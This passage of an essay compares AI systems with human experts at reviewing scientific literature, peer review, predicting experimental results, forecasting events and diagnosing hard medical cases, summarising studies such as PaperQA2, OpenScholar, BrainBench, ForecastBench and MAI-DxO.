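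An early attempt to bring out such a skill had little success. When Lin and colleagues put instructions and examples that encouraged truthfulness before their questions, GPT-3 made fewer false statements, but mostly because it gave more noncommittal answers. The share of its answers that were both true and informative did not rise significantly. Current models have had far more training in this respect, but the failures with retracted papers show that they can still miss a clear warning about a source.

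The other reply is that human experts learned from the same literature and make many of the same mistakes. *From neuromyths to neuroscience literacy* found that teachers in Chilean special schools knew basic facts about the brain fairly well but did worst on myths about education. Teachers who knew more about the brain in general were not significantly better at rejecting the myths. A model could easily be more accurate than these teachers and still repeat some of the myths they believe.

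Education is the teachers' own field, but the evidence against the myths comes largely from psychology and neuroscience, and specialists in those subjects would presumably do better. A specialist is also more likely to have heard that a well-known paper in her area was retracted. But when her whole field is wrong, she has no advantage over a model that repeats the field's error.

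## Reviewing the literature, compared with experts

Specialists who want to know what their field has found on a question usually search for papers, read them, set aside the weak ones and write up the rest, rather than rely on memory. Several groups of researchers have had AI systems do the same work and compared the results with what experts produced. These comparisons are the most direct tests of whether a model can write a better synthesis than one person can. We can learn much less from them about scaling, because almost every system had papers to read and didn't have to rely only on what the model had learned in training.

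### Searching for a single result

In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) compared biologists with PaperQA2, a system built on models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Those models are now several generations old, but the biologists worked under better conditions than people have in most later tests.

PaperQA2 lets a language model choose its next step from a set of tools. One tool turns the question into keywords and finds candidate papers. Another splits the papers into passages and picks the 30 most similar to the question on a numerical measure. A language model then summarises each passage, focusing on the question, and scores its relevance. The highest-scoring summaries go to a model that writes an answer with citations. If the search finds too little, the system can try other keywords or follow citations to and from the useful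 papers.

The 248 multiple-choice questions asked about obscure results from very recent papers. Each answer appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, so anyone answering had to find the right paper and read it. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science each answered some of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tools and their universities' journal subscriptions, and earned $3 to $12 a question depending on their results.

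PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all questions correctly, and the people averaged 67.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the questions each side chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the people 73.8%, which is a statistically significant gap. That means PaperQA2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions and the people to about 24%, because PaperQA2 much more often declined to answer when it hadn't found the correct answer.

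At least one person must have answered a larger share of the questions correctly than PaperQA2 did, because the people's average accuracy was higher. Their scores on the questions they answered had a standard deviation of 9.6 points. If such scores follow a bell curve, the best of nine people would typically reach about 88%, slightly above PaperQA2. The questions also came from all over biology, so probably few were in the speciality of the person answering.

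### Gene articles and contradictions

Skarlinski and colleagues also had their system write Wikipedia-style articles on 240 human genes. Each article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48. Experts checked 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia ones, without knowing which source each came from. The cited sources supported about 83% of the system's statements and about 62% of Wikipedia's. Some of Wikipedia's unsupported statements were true but had a missing or unsuitable citation. However, Wikipedia also had more reasoning errors, 26 compared with the system's 12.

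Wikipedia is a poor substitute for a specialist, because volunteers write it and nobody has to keep the article on a minor gene up to date. The graders also checked only what the articles said, so they would not have noticed if an article omitted an important finding. A statement can also be supported by a paper that has been retracted, so a supported statement may still be wrong.

For the third task, the system took claims from a paper and searched for other papers that contradicted them. In a test where about half the claims were known to be contradicted, it was right 73% of the time and wrongly flagged only 7% of the true claims, which implies that it caught only about 53% of the contradictions. When Skarlinski and colleagues ran it on 93 biology papers, it reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them. Nobody could check thousands of claims against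 a whole literature by hand, so even a system that misses many contradictions may find some that no person would have looked for.

### Written answers from 45 million papers

A synthesis draws on many papers, unlike a multiple-choice question whose answer is in one. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) tests written answers to questions such as how physicists can cool levitated nanoparticles. Its system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word blocks, and adds results from an academic search engine and the web. It ranks the passages by relevance, with some extra weight for citation counts, and uses at most three from each paper. A model then writes a draft, notes up to three things to improve, searches again if material is missing, rewrites the draft, and checks the citations.

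PhD students and postdoctoral researchers with more than three years' experience and publications in the field wrote the human answers, taking about an hour over each. Sixteen scientists then compared 108 of these answers with the AI systems' answers to the same questions:

| System | Share of comparisons in which it beat the expert's answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 32% |
| OpenScholar with an 8-billion-parameter model | 51% |
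| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |

*Nature* published the study in February 2026, with similar results. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the scientists found OpenScholar's answers more helpful than the experts' about 50 to 70% of the time. It also reports that OpenScholar scored 6.1% higher on correctness than GPT-4o and 5.5% higher than PaperQA2. The researchers say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

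Part of the preference may be for longer answers. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 words with one model and 1,447 with the other, while the experts' averaged 424. The paper attributes the systems' advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. Coverage is part of a good synthesis, but an expert who had taken a day instead of an hour could have covered more too.

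### How much the documents contribute

In OpenScholar's evaluation, an 8-billion-parameter model with access to papers had a higher win rate against experts (51%) than GPT-4o without them (32%). Adding the OpenScholar system to GPT-4o raised its win rate by 38 percentage points, to 70%, while replacing the smaller model with GPT-4o inside the system raised the rate by 19 points. This is only a rough comparison between the effects of the documents and the model, because the first gain includes the benefit of redrafting as well as retrieval, and the second includes every difference between the two models, not just size.

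The gap is widest for citations. When Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite recent literature from memory, it fabricated 78 to 90% of its references, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'. Larger models recall more real references, but a system that retrieves papers can copy references from them instead.

The quality of the model still matters, because it has to judge what the documents say. Using GPT-4 Turbo to summarise and score the passages made PaperQA2 significantly more accurate, but using GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 made it less accurate than leaving the step out. Skarlinski and colleagues concluded that a model needs a certain level of comprehension to do this step usefully. The system also did worse when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and couldn't go back to search again.

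### Ten headache specialists

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing language models with experts who are reviewing the literature in their own field. The ten specialists came from academic headache centres and had an average of 21.9 years' experience. Each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words, with references, on a different clinical question. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions using a shared system that searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and gave them the abstracts.

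Each specialist then assessed the four summaries for five questions written up by colleagues, without being told who or what had written them. They took a point off a perfect score of 10 for each flaw they found, and rated usefulness separately. The averages were:

| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
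| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, but with only 50 assessments, the study could easily miss a modest advantage. The gap in usefulness was 0.8 points (p = 0.057). If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The average scores for correctness were almost identical, though, and Sonnet lost fewer points than the specialists for fabricated content.

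The assessors chose the specialist's summary as the best of the four in 26 of 50 cases. They also identified the human author 64% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, so some of them may have favoured a summary because they recognised a colleague's style. In their comments, they gave other reasons, such as better references, drug doses and clinical judgement. A few mentioned content from full papers, which the models never saw. Giving the models those papers might have narrowed the gap, as might using newer models than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024.

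### A weather pattern and 102 articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* that more recent models still have trouble with a complete review. They used a published human review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. Its systematic search for articles containing that phrase had found 102, of which 18 discussed the plume substantively and 84 mentioned it in passing.

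In July and August 2026, five AI tools searched for the same articles and together found 57. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found 42 and ChatGPT's research mode found 40, both using GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini named 16. Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 and Claude's web version found 7, both using Claude Opus 5. Individual tools found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles, which matter far more than those with only a passing mention.

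Most of these failures had little to do with the models. When the researchers logged in to their university library and repeated the search with the same instructions, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code 79. So Claude Opus 5 found 7, 15 or 79 articles depending on the software it ran in and which websites it could access. One publisher had blocked Claude Code even from free articles. Another offers its older articles only as scanned images, which a program can't search for a phrase.

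The tools' reading was harder to fix. When given all 102 articles to classify, Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM all recognised the 18 substantial ones. But Claude Code also classed 40% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. Their quotations were nearly always accurate, so the tools were much more reliable at copying text than at judging how much it mattered.

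The same three tools then wrote syntheses on ten themes. Two experts rated each synthesis from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written it. Rater A had led the original review, and rater B was a storm researcher who had not worked on it.

| Tool | Accuracy, rater A | Accuracy, rater B | Insight, rater A | Insight, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
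| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. This matches the view of rater B, who called one answer "fine, but quite uninsightful". Rater A was more favourable, and scored Claude Code almost as highly for insight as for accuracy. The instructions may also have made the answers less insightful, because they heavily penalised unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation. Neither rater scored the published human review on the same scale, so it is unclear how far behind it the tools were.

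Both raters objected to how the tools described agreement among researchers. The tools had been instructed not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one, yet one synthesis claimed "absolute consensus", and all three used unusually confident language on this theme. One also described the plume as warm and moist. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several of the 102 articles make the same mistake. A model can read every relevant paper and still repeat an error that some of them share, and it took a specialist to notice this one.

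### Turning many sources into one account

In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026) divided reviewing into four tasks to find out where models struggle. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM 244 documents on AI and employment, ranging from research papers to news articles. Two experts set the standard and judged the results without knowing which system had produced them.

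The systems did well at routine work. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts on whether to include a document 82.8% of the time, and all four systems extracted more than 90% of titles and publishers correctly. Summaries of methods and key findings scored around 4 out of 5. Scores for future research directions averaged only 2.9 to 3.5. The systems were similarly weak at describing a study's limitations, and a system that can't identify those will have trouble deciding how much weight the study deserves.

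According to Shafqat and colleagues, performance fell most in this kind of interpretation and in synthesis across sources. The evidence on synthesis is weaker than the rest because they describe the tools' strengths and weaknesses without giving scores to compare with the other tasks. GPT-5 and NotebookLM covered all the required themes in detail, while the other two wrote more schematic summaries. Unlike the tools in the weather study, all four acknowledged that sources contradicted one another. This may be because the researchers asked them for the perspectives of different kinds of source and for unresolved questions.

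Experts also preferred human drafts in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which rates literature reviews through head-to-head comparisons. Open Deep Research, the best of the specialised systems, came within 12 points of the human drafts on structure but trailed by up to 144 points on other qualities. If these ratings work like chess ratings, experts would choose the human draft over Open Deep Research's between 52% and 70% of the time, depending on the quality being judged. Ordinary language models averaged more than 600 points below the human drafts, though this average doesn't show how well the best one did.

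Even a summary of a single paper can claim too much. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60, a summary stating that the drug lowers blood pressure extends the result to everyone. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested chatbots for this error in 2025. The chatbots overgeneralised findings more often than human experts did, and newer models did so more than older ones, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026).

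That last finding is unusual because most abilities improve from one generation of models to the next. One possible cause, though this is a guess, is that models are trained on people's ratings, and raters may prefer clear general statements to hedged ones. The effect on a synthesis could be large. If ten trials each tested a drug in a different narrow group and a model left out those restrictions, the ten studies would seem to agree about everyone.

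### Systematic reviews

Systematic reviews follow fixed rules, which makes a model's work on them easier to check. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the otto-SR project page, describes a system that screens studies and extracts their data. The system kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers, and both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. It extracted 93.1% of data items correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans. It also redid and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous medical reviews, in two days. Two of the updated reviews showed a statistically significant effect that the originals had not, and in one, an effect that had been significant no longer was.

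These are the developers' own figures, but the low human scores are plausible, because copying numbers from hundreds of papers is tedious and tiring. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that around 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

Others are more cautious about leaving the work to a model. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, had GPT-5 rank abstracts by how likely each was to belong in a Cochrane review. They concluded that people still need to read every abstract, because some of the studies that the reviews had included ranked low. This concern remains despite otto-SR's results, because a system that keeps 96.7% of relevant studies still loses about one in 30, and nobody can know in advance whether the lost study is a minor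 one or the largest trial.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, estimate that a model can screen 10,000 titles and abstracts in about four minutes, while a person would need 83 hours. They tested 11 models on three topics in materials science, using 200 to 440 expert-labelled papers per topic. Seven models scored above 90% on every topic, on a measure that gives equal weight to keeping relevant papers and rejecting irrelevant ones. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (December 2026) reported on a paper by academics at Oxford and Imperial College London, who expect reviews to become nearly 20 times faster but still want people to check them.

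Cochrane is running a larger trial, called CESAR, which tests AI tools while Cochrane authors update real reviews. Tahmasebi and colleagues explain that CESAR borrows a design from drug trials in which several treatments share one control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments as results come in. Cochrane plans to include about 15 review updates and was aiming for results in the latter part of 2026. Author teams have begun training on two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The trial compares AI-assisted teams with the traditional method, so it should give good evidence on whether AI helps reviewers, but it won't settle whether a model working alone can outperform them.

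### Reviews of unpublished papers

The most striking recent result in AI's favour comes from peer review, in which experts criticise a paper before publication. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 manuscripts from a service at Harvard that pays outside experts well to write long, constructive reviews. Specialists in each field chose the reviewers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they got as high or very high.

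Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript under two conditions. In the first, it had the human reviewers' instructions and could not search. In the second, it had instructions written for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the 134 human ones. A review counted as the winner only if GPT-5.5 chose it regardless of which review it read first.

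*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one every time. A model may be biased towards text by other models, so King and Worthington also asked three former editors of leading journals to judge ten of the pairs. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%), without knowing that a model had written it. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the manuscripts as the human reviews, and none cited a source that didn't exist. They still did better when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

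Thirty judgments about ten manuscripts is a small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss because the reviewers were working in their own fields, under better conditions than most journals offer, and one version of the AI could consult only the manuscript. The task is a limitation, though. Reviewers look for problems in a paper they have in hand, which tests judgment about evidence far more than coverage of a literature. Turner adds that the study doesn't address whether a sound paper is important enough to publish.

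Other comparisons of peer reviews are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

In the largest trial, a 2026 AI conference added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed.

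### Why the results conflict

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. The headache specialists were compared with models from around 2024, and King and Worthington's reviewers with one from 2026. King and Worthington had expected a mixed result based on research on earlier models. But age can't explain all of the disagreement, because the weather study used some of the newest models here and still found that they exaggerated agreement and were poor at judging which articles mattered.

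Access to papers accounts for at least as much of the difference. A model limited to abstracts will miss doses and exclusion rules that appear only in the full text, and one that can't get past a publisher's login may conclude that a topic has hardly been studied. The human experts in these studies usually had access to a university library, so where a model without that access did worse, part of the gap came from the papers it couldn't read.

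The studies also measure different things. OpenScholar's raters chose the answer they preferred, while PaperQA2 was scored on whether its answers were correct. Raters can prefer either the experts or the model for reasons other than correctness. The headache assessors found the specialists and Sonnet equally correct but still preferred the specialists, while OpenScholar's raters may have favored answers for being two or three times as long.

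The experts in these studies also vary widely. A doctoral student with a week to answer questions from all over biology is closer to a comparison across fields than a neurologist writing about headaches. An hour's work by a young researcher is much easier to beat than a review article that took months. None of these studies reports that a system outperformed the best available expert on each question, which the strongest form of the claim requires. Most compare the system with an average, or with whoever wrote the human version.

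Some tests could not have shown a model beating the experts. Shafqat and colleagues' screening test, Li and colleagues' test and the classification of weather articles all treat expert decisions as the correct answers, so a model loses a point when it disagrees with an expert who made a mistake. Similarly, in the search for weather articles, a tool would have received no credit for finding a relevant paper that the human reviewers had missed.

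None of these studies isolates the effect of model size. The headache study ran three models through one search system, which removes differences in retrieval, but the models came from different companies and had different training. Li and colleagues gave all 11 of their models the same instructions. All five commercial models exceeded 90% on every topic, but only two of the six models with openly available parameters did. The commercial models may well be larger, but their makers don't publish their sizes, and the models also differ in training. A cleaner test would run small and large versions of one model family through the same search system, with the same papers, and have specialists in the subject grade the results.

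## Predicting results and solving cases, compared with experts

Predictions are easier to score than written reviews because the outcome eventually shows whether they were right. They are also a demanding test of synthesis, because a forecaster has to infer the unpublished result of a new experiment from scattered earlier findings, some noisy or contradictory, and decide how much weight each deserves. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the forecaster could explain the evidence or tell a reader where it conflicts.

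### Picking the real result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes BrainBench, a test in which people and models pick the real abstract from a pair. One abstract in each pair was published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The other has the same background and methods but altered findings, for example with the roles of two brain regions swapped or "decreases" changed to "increases". Neuroscientists created 200 of these pairs.

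The models didn't write an answer. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity for both versions, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word given the words before it))

The average covers all the words in the abstract. A model that gave every word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and a larger difference between the two perplexities counted as greater confidence.

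The 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Guessing gets 50%, so if every answer came from either knowledge or a guess, knowledge accounted for about 63% of the models' answers and 27% of the neuroscientists'. The models were more accurate in all five subfields. When the researchers counted only the 20% of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, human accuracy rose only to 66.2%.

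This comes close to testing experts in their own field, and the models clearly did better. But the results can't show whether the models beat the best expert, because the participants gave only 1,011 answers in total, about six each, which is far too few to tell an outstanding neuroscientist from a lucky one.

The BrainBench results give little support to the idea that scaling explains why the models beat the experts. The models had between 6.7 billion and 180 billion parameters, and those with 7 billion did about as well as the larger ones. Models below this range did worse, so there may be a minimum size for doing well. Versions trained further for conversation scored about 3 percentage points lower than the originals. Extra training on neuroscience papers, however, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 83% to 86%.

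A model's size matters much more for recalling obscure facts than for predicting results on BrainBench, and the BrainBench researchers' explanation suggests why. They found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. The models also did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods too. The researchers suspect that models store papers they have seen only once as general patterns, such as which kinds of method tend to produce which kinds of result. A small model may have room for most of those patterns.

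Models take the test without retrieval or written reasoning, so it is unusually good evidence of what next-word training can do by itself. But it scores models on predicting the published result, so a model that predicted a fluke of the kind journals favour would still be marked correct.

### Other sciences and harder questions

Choosing between two abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from only a description of the experiment. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 questions of this harder kind, based on physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. About 40% were multiple-choice, and the rest required a written prediction or a number within an acceptable range. The models couldn't search the web, where they might have found the papers.

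The experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own specialities and got about 20% right. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%. Neither the experts nor the models did well, since guessing on only the multiple-choice questions would earn roughly 10 to 13% overall. The best models beat the average expert, but by a much smaller margin than in BrainBench.

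The experts had one large advantage, which was that they could tell when their predictions were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. They did better on the questions the experts had rated as predictable, so some questions really were easier, but the models' own ratings didn't reflect this.

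For someone planning experiments, that advantage may matter more than a few points of accuracy. But it applies to a minority of questions. The experts scored 20% overall, so if they scored at least 5% at every other rating, they gave the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions.

In BrainBench, by contrast, every model was more accurate when it was more confident. BrainBench used the models' internal probabilities to measure confidence, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 had already suggested that training after pretraining can damage calibration. A model's internal probabilities may therefore be a better guide to its reliability than its self-ratings. This probably explains why the results differed, but the studies also used different questions.

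When experts chose relevant earlier findings to add to a question, the models' accuracy rose by about 3 points on average, even if the models already knew those facts. Most models became less accurate when they had to write down the relevant background themselves. They knew much of what they needed but were poor at working out which parts mattered, which a reviewer has to do before weighing the evidence.

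Training on past outcomes can improve predictions much more. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of ideas from AI research and asked which idea in each pair had worked better in experiments. GPT-4.1 got 51% right. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes, it got 77% right on 1,585 newer ones. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, so the starting model also mattered, perhaps because of its size or how recent its knowledge was.

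The scores before training may understate the models' knowledge. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and marked the model wrong if its two answers disagreed. Guessing at random each time would therefore have scored 25%, not 50%.

They also compared their full system, which could search for earlier papers, with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language processing. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the system. Choosing the best researcher on each topic with hindsight gave 27 correct pairs. The system's two-pair lead over the best individuals could easily be luck, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. The system also had to learn from thousands of outcomes to reach its score. Still, this is one of the few studies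 to compare a system with the best experts.

### Crowds of models

Forecasters of elections, wars and interest rates usually give probabilities, and researchers grade these with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

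Early language models struggled to beat that 0.25. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) combined forecasts from twelve models, since averaging cancels independent errors. They asked each model three times about 31 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 925 people had made predictions. The median of the models' forecasts was more accurate than always predicting 50%, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the human median.

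With 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The models also leaned towards "yes": their average probabilities were above 50%, although only about half the events happened. Averaging the models' forecasts would not remove this error, because they share it. Showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median made their forecasts 17 to 28% more accurate, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still, which means the models gave the human median the wrong weight.

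Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeated the idea with 15 newer models and questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The fairest comparison uses the 94 questions that were settled after every model's training text ended. Douven used older questions to train two programs to combine the models' forecasts, and then tested them on these 94:

| Forecast | Brier score |
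|---|---|
| Simple average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Weighted combination (logistic regression) | 0.241 |

Both trained combinations beat every individual model, but only the weighted one did better than always saying 50%, and only slightly. Douven attributes the improvement to models with different errors correcting one another, and the weights did depend more on how unusual a model's errors were than on how accurate it was.

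Much of the improvement may simply come from making cautious forecasts. One formula that Douven recovered used only two models and scored 0.243. It applies the function σ to the difference between their probabilities, so its forecasts always lie between 27% and 73%, which limits how wrong they can be. Caution can't explain all of the gain, however, because the trained combinations also picked the right side more often, on 57% and 61% of the questions, compared with 51% for the simple average.

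The market did far better. On Douven's main set of 208 questions, which included older ones, the simple average of the models scored 0.266. Market prices from August 2025, when the most recent training text ended, scored 0.132. Each individual model also did worse than the market price on the date its training text ended. Douven did not compare the market with the trained combinations, so it is not certain that the market would beat them, though 0.132 is far below 0.241. Traders with money or reputation at stake can follow a story for weeks and react to one another, while these models had to answer briefly from memory.

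Douven's comparison by size suggests that older results may overstate the benefits of scaling. On all 208 questions, the average score of five small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, was 35.8% worse than that of ten commercial ones. On the 94 newer questions, the gap shrank to 8.9%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from newer models having already read the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a similar reason for doubting claims that AI beats top forecasters when they rest on questions already settled, since information about the outcome tends to leak into the test. The smaller gap is weak evidence against scaling, though, because both groups did worse than the 50% rule and there was little skill to compare.

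Language models can still agree on most predictions when they have access to the web. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026), four leading models researched and predicted all 104 matches. They favoured the same outcome in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Some agreement is natural when one team is clearly stronger, but when four models agree this often, using all of them adds little to using one.

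### The best human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked near the top of forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By then, models had overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard within a year.

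By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

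Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute had acknowledged that it was extrapolating from old forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a reason to object, but a team that kept updating its forecasts would probably have been harder to beat.

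Its other objection is that ForecastBench shows some systems the current market price, and a model that repeats the price has synthesised very little. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that demonstrably beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, but on these questions neither the best system nor the best people had shown that they could add information to the market price.

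Metaculus has compared AI systems with people more recently. In each season of its FutureEval contest, a team of professional forecasters competes with a team of AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score, in points per question, where zero means a tie and a negative number means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
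| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). Individually, however, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, even though the 274 bots had many more chances of a lucky season. The professionals' lead is narrowing, since they took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than a team of the best ten.

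Alexander (2026) puts AI slightly further ahead. He wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, adding search and voting to a model gives it a modest advantage, and most of the progress comes from better models, which are not necessarily larger. Conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are still largely untested. They are closer to what people want from a synthesis because they are about cause and effect.

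de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a useful witness because he changed his mind. In 2025, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, he judged that they were close, with AI systems holding five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament and one of them in first. He now works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him an interest in that conclusion.

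Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting. That has held so far, but only barely. If most of the remaining error comes from events being inherently unpredictable, the bots' scores should level off near a tie; otherwise, they should keep rising. The scores changed too little between spring and summer to show which is more likely.

### Diagnosing difficult patients

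Diagnosis resembles prediction because a doctor must combine incomplete evidence and can later turn out to be right or wrong. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, a system called MAI-DxO and a group of doctors worked through simulated cases, asking for a patient's history and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

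The journal had published the hard cases along with their diagnoses, so the models may have read some of the answers in training. The emergency cases came from hospital data, which the models seem less likely to have seen, and the system scored almost as high on them. The system's lead fell from 47 points to 33 on the typical cases, mainly because the doctors did better on them.

All the doctors were generalists. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to a specialist or a team of specialists. The comparison is therefore mostly across fields. A general practitioner's failure to recognise a rare blood disorder is little evidence of how a haematologist would have done. The comparison is still the relevant one for a patient who can only see a generalist.

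The Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) puts the doctors' accuracy on the 304 hard cases at 22% without reference materials. Textbooks and web searches therefore added 14 points, but most of the gap remained. Doctors must already suspect the right disease to find the right page, and a model with broad stored knowledge may have an advantage at that stage.

MAI-DxO is also more than a language model, since it runs several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge one another and weigh the cost of each test. According to 凤凰网, the study's data show that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's structure adding to it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. This is better evidence for progress in models than for the value of debate among them, but OpenAI changed far more than size between models.

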